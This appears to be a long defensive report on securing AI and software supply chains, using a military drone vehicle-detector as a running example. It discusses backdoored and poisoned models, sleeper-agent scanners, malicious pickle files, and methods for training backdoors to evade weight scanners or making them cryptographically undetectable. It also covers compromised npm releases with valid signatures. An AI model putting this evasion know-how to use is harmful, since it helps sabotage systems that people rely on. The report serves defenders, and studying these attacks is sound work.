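A person who downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data or compare the file with the original weights, as *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out. A valid signature would not rule out a backdoor.

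### Model files that run code

A model can also carry ordinary malware, which harms the machine that loads it whether or not the model works properly. To save or share objects in memory, software must first convert them into a file, which is called serialisation. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. Rebuilding some objects requires calling a function, so a pickle file can include function calls, which the program that loads the file runs. An attacker can add a call that runs when a developer opens the model, before anyone has had a chance to test it.

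Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners cite 2025 research in which malicious files still got past the security checks on popular sharing sites. The damage is similar to that from a malicious software package.

Two measures prevent most of this, and the agencies say that they rarely have significant downsides. The first is a weights-only format, such as safetensors, which holds numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but no instructions for the loading program to run. The second is a safe loading setting for older files, which limits the loader to rebuilding a short list of harmless object types. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, made this setting the default in version 2.6, in January 2025. Developers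 can still switch it off, and many older guides recommend doing so when a file won't open. Versions of PyTorch before 2.6 also had a flaw that let a malicious file run code even with the setting on.

Neither measure covers code shipped with the weights. A model may come with its own scripts for installation, for preparing inputs or for defining its structure, and all of these run as normal programs. TrojAI's researchers describe backdoors in the structure itself, for example in a doctored version of a standard component. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, which antivirus tools rarely scan. The pieces do nothing by themselves, but another program on the machine can reassemble them.

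A weights-only file can still carry a backdoor, because a backdoor consists only of weights. The contractor could load the downloaded model on an isolated machine, convert it to safetensors and scan it for malware, and the detector would still miss the marked trucks. For this reason, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first line of defence for code but treats backdoors in weights as a separate and subtler research problem.

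### What TrojAI found

The largest public attempt to detect backdoors came from IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services. Its TrojAI programme started in 2020 and focused on models that someone else had already trained, since that is what most buyers have. NIST and other testers produced clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, and the testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The tests began with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, malware analysis and, near the end, language models.

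Two methods of detecting backdoors worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has known clean and backdoored examples to compare with. In large models, the other weights obscure the signs of a backdoor. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that makes the model switch to a particular output. If adding one small patch to nearly any image makes the model give the same answer, the patch may be a trigger. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

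False alarms were a constant problem, partly because clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. The TrojAI teams call such accidental shortcuts natural trojans. If the drone contractor's detector learned to associate trucks with roads, it might miss any truck parked under trees. A scanner that flagged the detector as sabotaged would be mistaken, but the weakness would still be dangerous because an adversary who discovered it could use it without having tampered with anything.

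Detectors also tended to work best on the round their makers had tuned them for. They still worked well when the model design changed, but their results depended heavily on training details such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. A defender would not know these details for a downloaded model.

The programme's testers also tried detectors on backdoors that work less reliably. They scored each detector by the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a round on question answering, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. In a round on language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on the original test, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On a small sample of 12 models with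 less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely and the worst fell to about the level of guessing.

A weak backdoor is enough for some attacks but not others. If a trigger works half the time, an attacker who needs only one success from a busy coding agent will soon get it. But if a convoy of ten marked trucks must all get past the drone detector, it would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, assuming the detector misses each truck independently. With a trigger that works 95% of the time, the convoy would get through about 60% of the time. An attacker who wants to hide a convoy therefore needs a strong backdoor, which is the kind that backdoor detectors find most easily.

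TrojAI did not test frontier models, agents or models designed for long reasoning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes removing a backdoor without harming the model as an unsolved problem. Repairs could weaken backdoors, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was free of them.

### Scanners since TrojAI

In February 2026, Microsoft published what appears to be the most practical scanner for backdoored language models. It relies on three observations. The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. A damaged or partial trigger often still works, so a defender doesn't have to guess it exactly. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and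 ranks them as possible triggers. It requires access to the model's weights, but the defender doesn't need to know what the backdoor does.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to the company's research paper, it detected 36 of 41 models whose triggers produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Microsoft says the method works best on this kind of backdoor, and that backdoors producing varied insecure code are harder to reconstruct. The scanner works only on language models, so it would not help with the drone detector.

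Other scanners have been tested less thoroughly. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 40 responses from a single backdoored model, half of them with the trigger, so it can't show how often the method would wrongly flag other models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried its method on a copy of the "Sleeper Agents" set-up and produced a cluster of phrases about deployment, close to the real trigger word. None of them set off the backdoor, but an analyst might well guess the trigger from them, at least when it has a recognisable meaning.

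Attackers can also study the scanner and train a backdoor to evade it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched model weights for triggers without running the model. On two small language models, the method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew which weights the scanner examined and trained the backdoor to avoid leaving its clearest marks there. The scanner's success rate fell to 0 of 16, and in the cases Khilar reports the backdoor remained just as reliable. Traces of the trigger remained, so a better scanner might recover some of them, but the attacker could adapt again. A state that wanted to sabotage a military model would presumably test the backdoor against every published scanner first.

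Benchmarks that compare methods on equal terms show similar results. *ToxScreen* (2026) assumes that the defender knows what kind of harm the attacker wants to cause and has to find the trigger. Some of its poisoned models were detectable in other ways, because they scored oddly on truthfulness tests or became easier to prompt into breaking their rules in general. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches often found ordinary jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards without a planted trigger.

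### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that no feasible test can detect some backdoors. In the paper's first construction, the attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the model. The model gives the attacker's output when an input contains a valid signature and its normal answer otherwise. Making a valid signature requires a secret key, so a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge one to notice the backdoor. Cryptographers believe that forging one takes more computing power than anyone has.

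A tester with the weights might spot the added check. The paper's second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. It applies to a narrower class of models, in which the developer picks features at random and learns only how to combine them. The attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with those random choices.

Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, which few experts doubt. Two other limits are more important. The attacker has to control the training, as a dishonest supplier would. The second result is also about models that pick their features at random, so it doesn't carry over directly to modern detectors and language models, which learn their features.

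*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an outsider who can only poison data can't achieve the same secrecy. If training on poisoned examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn it by running the same training procedure. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no set-up produced a working backdoor whose trigger the defender could not learn.

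The result depends on labelled examples, which a buyer who has never seen the backdoor activate does not have. Kaneko says that reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting that one exists. The result would help most after an incident, when investigators have some triggered inputs and want to know what else would activate the backdoor.

### What a scanner's warning is worth

Suppose that one pretrained model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Of 100,000 models, 100 are bad and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, or 4,995. The chance that a flagged model is bad is

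95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 2%.

The scanner is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a model is sabotaged from one in 1,000 to about one in 54, and a pass lowers it to roughly one in 19,000. But a buyer who rejected every flagged model would throw away more than 50 good ones for each sabotaged one.

For half of a scanner's flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Showing that a scanner meets that rate would take tests on around 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's 13 clean models are far too few, since a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms on 13 models about half the time.

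Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it also had the same error rates, about 26% of the models that both scanners flagged would be sabotaged. That figure is optimistic, because a clean model with an accidental shortcut, known as a natural trojan, might well set off both.

The base rate of one bad model in 1,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate. It might be far too high for popular models on a public hub and far too low for a model that an adversary knows a military will use. If one model in ten were bad, about 68% of flagged models would actually be bad. The 95% detection rate is less certain than the base rate because it describes backdoors like those in the test set. Against an attacker like the one Khilar simulated, it could be close to zero, and a clean result would then be almost no evidence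 that a model is safe, whatever the base rate.

### Defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor

Since scanners are unreliable, a buyer has reason to look for measures it can apply without knowing whether a model is bad. In its last year, TrojAI tested ways of repairing models. According to the program, work by Goldwasser and others provides evidence that repair might succeed even where detection fails. A contractor could in principle repair every model it downloads, but the models would lose some accuracy and the contractor would have no proof that the repair had worked.

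Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger was, the agent eventually has to issue a command, and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), a list of permitted commands or a person's approval can stop it there. These checks also protect against the agent's ordinary mistakes, which makes the effort easier to justify.

Sabotage is harder to contain in a vehicle detector, because missing a truck produces no action to block. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners suggest training several models on different data and investigating where they disagree. A second detector without the backdoor would mark trucks that the first one missed. The two would need different labels and different base models, and the contractor would have to ask where both base models came from, since both could inherit the same backdoor if they were derived from the same earlier model.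 The agencies concede that the method takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low.

The military could also have analysts recheck a random sample of drone frames by hand. If marked trucks were driving around, the analysts would eventually find some that the detector had missed, which would give them the labelled examples that Kaneko's method requires. If the adversary saved the mark for a war, the analysts would find no such examples until then.

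## How can a buyer check where a component came from?

A buyer can compare a file's hash with a known one, verify a digital signature, ask for a bill of materials, check a signed record of how the supplier built the component, or rebuild the component and compare the results. The effort rises roughly in that order. These checks give evidence about a component's origin, but a component from the right source can still be harmful.

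### Pinned versions and hashes

The easiest check is to pin each component to an exact version and hash. The contractor in the drone-image example would keep a lockfile listing the version and hash of each of its 300 packages. On every install, the package manager recomputes the hash of each download and stops if any hash differs from the one listed. The usual hash function, SHA-256, has about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

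A version number alone identifies code less reliably than a hash, because a publisher can often attach the same number to different code. When TeamPCP moved the tags on Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code, pipelines pinned to those tags ran it. A pipeline pinned to the hash of the original code would have kept using the old version.

Names are even less reliable for models. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that the compressed model keeps its old name even though it may be less accurate. Its hash changes, so a buyer who pins by hash will notice the substitution. Cesarano and Monperrus also describe adapters, small files of fine-tuning changes that work properly only with one exact version of a base model. No package manager checks that an adapter matches its base model, so the contractor should record their hashes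 together. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners recommend keeping a registry of the model versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer pinned it. If the file was already malicious, every install from that lockfile will include the malware. After an attack on an npm package in September 2026, the security firm CloudSEK advised developers to treat any lockfile that pinned the bad version as a sign of compromise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

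Pinning takes almost no computing time, but security fixes stop arriving automatically, so someone has to review updates for all 300 packages. Pinning also doesn't work for a model that the contractor reaches only through a vendor's online service, because the contractor has no file to hash.

### Digital signatures

A published hash helps only if the buyer gets it from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If a model hub displays both the file and its hash, an intruder on the hub can replace both. A digital signature avoids this problem because making one requires a private key, which the publisher keeps secret. Checking one requires only the matching public key:

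1. The buyer computes the hash of the file they received.
2. They use the public key to verify the signature against that hash. If this fails, either the file has changed or a different key signed it.
3. They check whose key it is, for example with a certificate, in which an organisation they trust vouches that the key belongs to a named person or company.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows how the second step works. The public key consists of the numbers 55 and 3, and the private key is 27. Suppose that the file's hash is 8. The publisher raises 8 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and uses the remainder as the signature:

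8^27 mod 55 = 2.

The buyer cubes the signature and again takes the remainder:

2^3 mod 55 = 8.

This matches the hash, so the buyer accepts the signature. If someone had changed the file so that its hash became 9, the buyer would still get 8 from the signature and reject the file. To forge a new signature, the attacker would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9. With numbers this small, they would soon find 4 by trial and error, but real RSA keys typically have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to find such a number in a reasonable time without the private key.

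Buyers can easily neglect the third step. Anyone can create a pair of keys, so a malicious file signed with an attacker's own key will pass the second step. Even a signature made with the right key doesn't prove that the key's owner was honest or that nobody had stolen the key.

Most of the work in signing is protecting the private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, largely removes that work. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that a model's training workflow prove its identity to Sigstore and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a log, which the company can check for unexpected signatures. An attacker can still take over an account or workflow that is allowed to sign.

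### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of several files, and changing the settings can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, therefore created a format for signing the files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing tool lists every file with its hash in a manifest, which can also cover datasets, and then signs the manifest. It stores the signed manifest separately, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

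Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, their own organisation's certificates or Sigstore, so a defence contractor could use OMS without relying on a public signing service. The command for verifying a Sigstore-signed model includes the expected signer and the service that confirmed the signer's identity, which makes the third step harder to skip.

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time someone uploads it to a hub, selects it for an application or uses it to make another model. The contractor should therefore check the pretrained model before fine-tuning it, and the military customer should check the finished detector before installing it.

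Suppose an intruder on the hub replaces the pretrained model's weights with a backdoored version. The contractor runs the OMS tool, which first confirms that the publisher signed the manifest. It then hashes the weights file and gets a result that starts with c27e, but the manifest lists one that starts with 3f9a. The tool reports a mismatch and the contractor rejects the model.

The intruder could also write a new manifest and sign it with another key. The hashes would match and the signature would be mathematically valid, but the signer would not be the expected publisher. The intruder's best option might be to delete the signature, which would work if the contractor accepted unsigned models.

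### From SBOM to AIBOM

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a delivery, which a signature covers only as a whole. The list is most useful after someone discovers a problem with a component. For example, when version 2.4.6 of mistralai was found to be malicious, a company with an accurate SBOM for each product could search the SBOMs to see which products used that version.

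For five years, a component list could meet the US government's minimum and still be of little use for checking files. FOSSA's *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements* gives the seven fields in the 2021 minimum as supplier, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationship, author and timestamp. Neither hashes nor a signature on the list were required, so a buyer might learn from the list that a product contained version 2 of a package, but not whether the file they had received was genuine.

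In July 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US civilian networks, replaced that minimum with its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Agencies from more than a dozen countries co-authored it. It has ten new fields, according to the Australian co-author, ASD's ACSC (2026). They include each component's hash and the algorithm used to compute it, the licence, and the SBOM author's signature. Another new field, generation context, gives the stage at which someone made the list. A list made from source code, for example, can miss components that the build adds later.

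AI systems need more than an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should cover models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI SBOMs in May 2026. These supplement the ordinary SBOM elements rather than replace them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says it expects the G7 document to change as AI develops.

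Developers mainly use two machine-readable formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX added a section for model cards in version 1.5, and SPDX added separate profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. The table compares an ordinary SBOM with an AIBOM and lists the main fields for each item in both formats.

| Information | Ordinary SBOM | AIBOM | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Component producer | Also who trained each model or compiled each dataset | supplier, manufacturer | suppliedBy, originatedBy |
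| Identity | Name, version, unique identifier | The same for models and datasets | name, version, purl | name, packageVersion, packageUrl |
| Fingerprint | Hash and algorithm | The same for weights and data files | hashes | verifiedUsing |
| Licence | Component licence | Also the terms of use for data | licenses | hasDeclaredLicense |
| Relationships | Dependencies | Also the base model | dependencies, pedigree | dependsOn, descendantOf |
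| Training | None | Type of model and how its maker trained it | modelParameters | typeOfModel, informationAboutTraining |
| Training data | None | Source and sensitivity | datasets, governance | trainedOn, dataCollectionProcess, confidentialityLevel |
| Performance | None | Test results and known limits | quantitativeAnalysis, considerations | metric, limitation |
| AI security | None | Defences against manipulated inputs, including prompts | Custom properties | Comments or extensions |

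A short AIBOM for the vehicle detector might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

| Component | Maker | Version and hash | Derived from or trained on | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle-detector (model) | The contractor | 1.4, 7b1e… | aerial-base, aerial-photos, drone-frames | Finds 94% of trucks in tests; not tested in snow |
| aerial-base (pretrained model) | A university laboratory | 2.0, 3f9a… | "Images from the web" | No list of images or labellers |
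| aerial-photos (public dataset) | A volunteer project | 6, a48c… | Photographs from several websites | Most photographers unknown |
| drone-frames (private dataset) | The military; labels by an outside firm | 12, e05d… | Several thousand drone frames | Sensitive; the firm holds the labellers' names |
| Software | Various | 300 packages in an attached SBOM | Not applicable | Hash for every package |

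If the volunteers behind aerial-photos announced that someone had poisoned version 6, the contractor would know within minutes that detector 1.4 was affected. But if someone found a problem in a large collection of web images, the contractor could not tell whether aerial-base had used it, and the laboratory might no longer know either. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that developers can't reconstruct a training record afterwards, whereas with ordinary software they could at least try by repeating the build.

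An AIBOM is also only as reliable as the people who fill it in. Nobody can confirm from a model's weights that aerial-photos was its only public dataset. In an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX describe a model's lineage without any cryptographic check that the description is true. A signature on the AIBOM identifies who made its claims, which may help in a dispute, but it doesn't show that they are true.

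A list of ordinary software can have gaps even if whoever wrote it was honest. Developers often build on bundles of software that others have assembled from several sources, and Cesarano and Monperrus say that no single file lists everything in the result. The list may also leave out build tools such as Trivy.

Software can list the 300 packages automatically, so most of the work in making an AIBOM is recording the data and models by hand. An adversary could use a complete list to choose which packages and datasets to target, so a military supplier has reason to share it only with its customer.

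### Signed build records

A build record, or provenance record, describes who built a file, by what process and from which source code. The contractor's customer can use one to check that the detector's software came from the contractor's repository and usual build service, rather than from someone's laptop.

The main standard for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025, as SLSA (2025) announced. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels of assurance:

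- **Level 0** has no requirements.
- **Level 1** requires a build record, which may be incomplete and unsigned. It helps to catch mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code, but an attacker can easily forge it.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service that creates and signs the record itself. The signature lets a buyer detect changes made after the build. Forging the record now takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one.
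- **Level 3** requires the build service to keep separate builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing key away from any steps that the developer has defined. It aims to prevent tampering during the build, including by insiders and people with stolen credentials.

An attacker who stole a password and uploaded a malicious package directly could not produce a Level 2 record from the official build service. The buyer would notice the attack only if they checked for the record and knew which repository and build service to expect. Moving to a hosted build service takes moderate effort. Level 3 usually requires significant changes to the service itself, so a small contractor would probably have to choose a provider that had already made them.

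Level 3 protects the key that signs the record, but it doesn't stop a compromised scanner from reading other secrets that developers leave within its reach, as happened at LiteLLM.

The build levels don't cover what happens to the source code before the build, so version 1.2 added a Source Track for how people write, review and manage code. Two more tracks are still drafts. According to SLSA's *Current activities*, the build environment track would use hardware support to check the computer that runs the build against known good values. The other would record how developers bring in dependencies.

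### Rebuilding the component

A reproducible build can expose tampering even by someone who controls the build service and can issue valid records. If two organisations build the program on separate machines and compare hashes, an attacker would have to compromise both builds in the same way to avoid detection. But if the source code is malicious, every rebuild will include the malicious code and the hashes will match.

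The developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the current time, and the buyer has to pay for a second build. Rebuilding all 300 packages would be a lot of work, so the contractor might start with the ones that run with the most access.

NCSC-NZ and its partners also recommend reproducible builds for models. In their description, developers release a model's components and build instructions, and the user creates the model and compares its checksum. This works for steps such as converting a file to another format, but usually not for training, where rounding makes even simple sums depend on their order:

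(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

These are the results on a typical computer, and training involves vast numbers of such sums.

Small training runs are easier to reproduce. PyTorch has a setting that restricts it to repeatable operations, though this usually makes training slower. With that setting, the contractor could probably fine-tune its detector twice on the same type of chip, with the same software, and get identical weights. Identical results aren't guaranteed on other machines or software versions, so a customer with different chips might get different weights even if the contractor's account of the training is true.

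Cesarano and Monperrus mention two alternatives to relying on a signed training record when an exact rerun isn't possible. One is to measure how much untampered runs normally differ and check that a new run falls within that range, though comparing ordinary accuracy would not reveal a backdoor. The other is to use processors that can produce cryptographic evidence of which program they ran. They consider both promising but say that neither yet exists at the scale of frontier training runs.

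### A poisoned model that passes every check

Now suppose nobody tampers with the hub, but a worker at the labelling firm leaves out the boxes around trucks with a certain painted mark. The firm signs the labelled frames and sends them to the contractor.

The hash matches because these are the labels that the firm delivered, and the firm's signature is genuine. The contractor's AIBOM correctly lists the dataset and the firm. A Level 3 build service fine-tunes the model and accurately records the code, base model and data. If the customer could rerun the training exactly, they would get the same backdoor. The customer verifies the contractor's signature on the finished detector and installs it. Every check passes even though the detector misses the marked trucks. NCSC-NZ and its partners concede this limit for data.

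The checks still narrow down who could have sabotaged the detector. An outsider can no longer replace a file on the hub and has to influence someone who legitimately supplies data, code or models. If an analyst later discovers the backdoor, the hashes and records will show which batch of labels went into which version. The contractor can then remove that batch, retrain the model and find out what else the same firm labelled.

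### Valid records for malicious packages

Several times in 2026, attackers targeting software packages took over accounts that were allowed to start a release and used the real build system to sign their malware.

On 1 June, someone with access to a Red Hat maintainer's account published more than 30 npm packages containing a worm that stole credentials. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the packages carried valid SLSA provenance. The attacker had put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches (separate lines of development in a repository) without changing the protected main branch.

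On 4 August, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. The malicious code went straight to the main branch, and the poisoned versions had valid provenance. The worm inside them spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours, according to the SC Media commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*.

The September attack that CloudSEK investigated was much smaller. The attacker used a maintainer's account to change the release workflow of the npm package dforge-mcp so that new versions would be published without anyone's approval. The malicious version was the latest release for about 35 minutes. Its build record was valid and correctly listed the attacker's change to the code. As CloudSEK put it, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The firm found no evidence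 that the attack had compromised an organisation. It linked the malware to a campaign that other researchers attribute to North Korea, but its own check did not confirm the attribution.

A buyer who accepted only releases from the main branch could have rejected the Red Hat packages, but would have accepted the other two. Requiring a second person to approve every change would make one stolen account less useful, but would not have been enough against the October LiteLLM attacker, who controlled two engineers' accounts. SLSA covers this requirement in its Source Track rather than its build levels.

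### The flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a way to get a valid build record without stealing any account. It exploits Trusted Publishing, a feature that npm introduced to replace long-lived passwords and tokens. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that a package's maintainer registers a GitHub repository and a workflow file with npm as a permitted source of new releases. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which it exchanges with npm for a publishing credential that lasts only a few minutes.

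GitHub gives every repository a changeable name and a permanent number. Its tokens contained both, but npm checked only the name. Suppose that a maintainer registers the repository alice/tool with npm and later renames it acme/tool without updating npm. The old name becomes available, so an attacker can create a new alice/tool and add a workflow file with the expected filename. GitHub correctly confirms that the workflow belongs to alice/tool, so npm lets the workflow publish a new version of the maintainer's package.

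Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories. It counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages only several hundred downloads each, but something important can still depend on a little-used package. GitHub had already retired the names of some popular repositories, and Bloom says it counted only names that an attacker could claim. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

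In April, GitHub (2026), which owns npm, had warned of the same danger with cloud accounts, where the new owner of a recycled name might be able to enter accounts that still trusted the old owner. It announced that the identity in the tokens used for this access would include permanent numbers, automatically for repositories created after 18 June. Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later, but did not announce the fix until 2 October.

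A new Trusted Publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours if nobody uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub hasn't said whether it also tied configurations already in use to their repositories' permanent identities. Bloom says npm's equivalent feature for GitLab, another code-hosting site, has the same weakness.

Users can check that a package's build record lists the repository they expect, as Help Net Security recommends. This would expose the false alice/tool to someone who knew that the project had moved to acme/tool, but not to someone who remembered only the old name. Comparing the permanent numbers would be safer, but the user would need to have recorded the right one before the attack.

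### When the evidence is missing

Buyers can check only the evidence that suppliers provide, and suppliers often provide little for models, as the gaps in Hugging Face's provenance records show. Some provide more. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated OMS. Sigstore still labelled the signing software as alpha in *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

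These examples show that signing is practical for large publishers, but they don't show how many buyers verify the signatures. A count of signed models would overstate the protection if most developers downloaded them without checking. SBOMs have the same problem, since a supplier can produce one to satisfy a contract and the customer may never read it.

Patchy adoption of signing also makes it harder to set a rule for unsigned models. If the contractor rejected them all, it would have few public models to choose from. If it accepted them all, an intruder could get a tampered model through by removing the signature. A workable compromise is for the contractor to list the publishers that always sign their models, and to reject any unsigned model attributed to them. For other publishers, it would have to pin the hash of the first copy it downloads, which protects against later swaps but not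 against a bad first copy.

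## What should developers know, and does training them help?

Developers of military AI need to recognise a suspicious package or model file, protect their keys, ask where a dataset came from and report problems quickly. They also need to expect that an adversary may approach them in person. It is less clear that training gives them these habits. The largest field trials tested anti-phishing training (phishing means sending messages meant to trick people into revealing a password or clicking a link) and found small effects or none. Studies of developers are much smaller, and in some, people understood a risk but didn't act on it.

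### What awareness means in practice

Before installing a package for the drone detector, a developer should check its exact name, since the October attacker's repository differed from LiteLLM's real one by a single hyphen. She should be wary of a version published an hour ago, or one with no matching release in the project's own repository. If a pretrained model comes only as a pickle file, she should ask for a safetensors version or open the file on an isolated machine. She should be suspicious of a file that opens only with safe loading switched off.

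Handling keys well means giving each one as little access and as short a lifetime as possible, keeping it out of repositories, and revoking it if it leaks. LiteLLM's staff knew their master key had been exposed, but nobody revoked it. Developers therefore need to know who revokes keys and how to confirm that a revoked key no longer works.

New Zealand's NCSC and its partners suggest asking data suppliers where they get their data and how they know nobody has tampered with it. They also recommend keeping outside data on an isolated system until someone has tested it. The drone contractor could ask its labelling firm who drew the boxes and whether a second person checked any of them.

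The same agencies recommend clear channels for raising supply-chain concerns and a response plan for incidents. Early reports from users can matter a lot. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how someone hid cryptocurrency miners in Ultralytics, a computer-vision package. Developers noticed that the version on PyPI didn't match the source code, and worked out in public what had happened and how to limit the damage. An engineer on a classified project can't post her suspicions on GitHub, so she needs an internal contact who will answer just as quickly. The House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 defence bill, which is not yet law, proposes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

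### Developers as targets

An adversary can also target the people who build the system. A foreign intelligence service might recruit an engineer, perhaps starting with a harmless-looking request such as a paid consulting call. An attacker might pose as a recruiter and send a coding exercise that runs malware, or pose as a colleague who has lost a security token. An impostor could apply for a job on the project.

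The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October impersonated two engineers at once, so one appeared to approve the other's release. A developer who knows this can happen will confirm an unusual request through another channel, for example by calling the colleague on a number the developer already has.

Training does little about an insider who has decided to help an adversary, because that person knows the rules and means to break them. It might help colleagues notice and report odd behaviour. Limits on what one person can do are probably more useful, such as a second approver and logs that developers can't delete. Suppose that a labeller leaves the boxes off 50 frames containing marked trucks, and that the contractor has someone else relabel a random 5% of all frames. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 50 is

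1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

The second labeller would then have to notice the missing box and tell someone. The check would also miss poisoned examples whose labels look correct.

### Problems that developers report

Nguyen and colleagues studied which security problems come up in the daily work of open-source AI projects. They began with 687,653 models on Hugging Face that had at least one like and one download, and followed the links in their descriptions to GitHub. This gave them about 2.2 million discussions. A search for words such as "vulnerability" picked out only about 1%, so they labelled 723 posts by hand and used them to train a small language model to recognise security discussions that lacked those words. This produced a collection of 312,868 posts, about 14% of the total.

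They drew a random sample, threw out the posts that weren't about security, and coded the remaining 753 by hand. They found 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution, which they grouped into four themes. The table counts mentions, and a post can contain several.

| Theme | Example of a problem | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and software | A setting that exposes a private server to the internet | 945 | 369 |
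| Outside tools and services | An outdated package with a known flaw | 339 | 289 |
| Models | A model that writes insecure code | 164 | 33 |
| Data | A dataset with links to phishing sites | 77 | 6 |

The most common problem, with 325 mentions, was incompatible components that made a system crash or become unstable. Nguyen and colleagues count accidents that make a system unavailable as security problems, though many engineers would call this a bug. Without the mentions of incompatibility, systems and software would still account for about half of the remaining mentions. Loading unsafe files such as pickles was mentioned 85 times.

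Better-informed developers might have avoided some of these lapses. Users of ComfyUI, a program for generating images, copied a command-line option without understanding it and exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet. The maintainers of Keras Tuner, which helps developers choose training settings, ran an automated task with a token that could write to everything in the repository. An attacker who compromised one dependency in that pipeline could have used the token to publish malicious releases.

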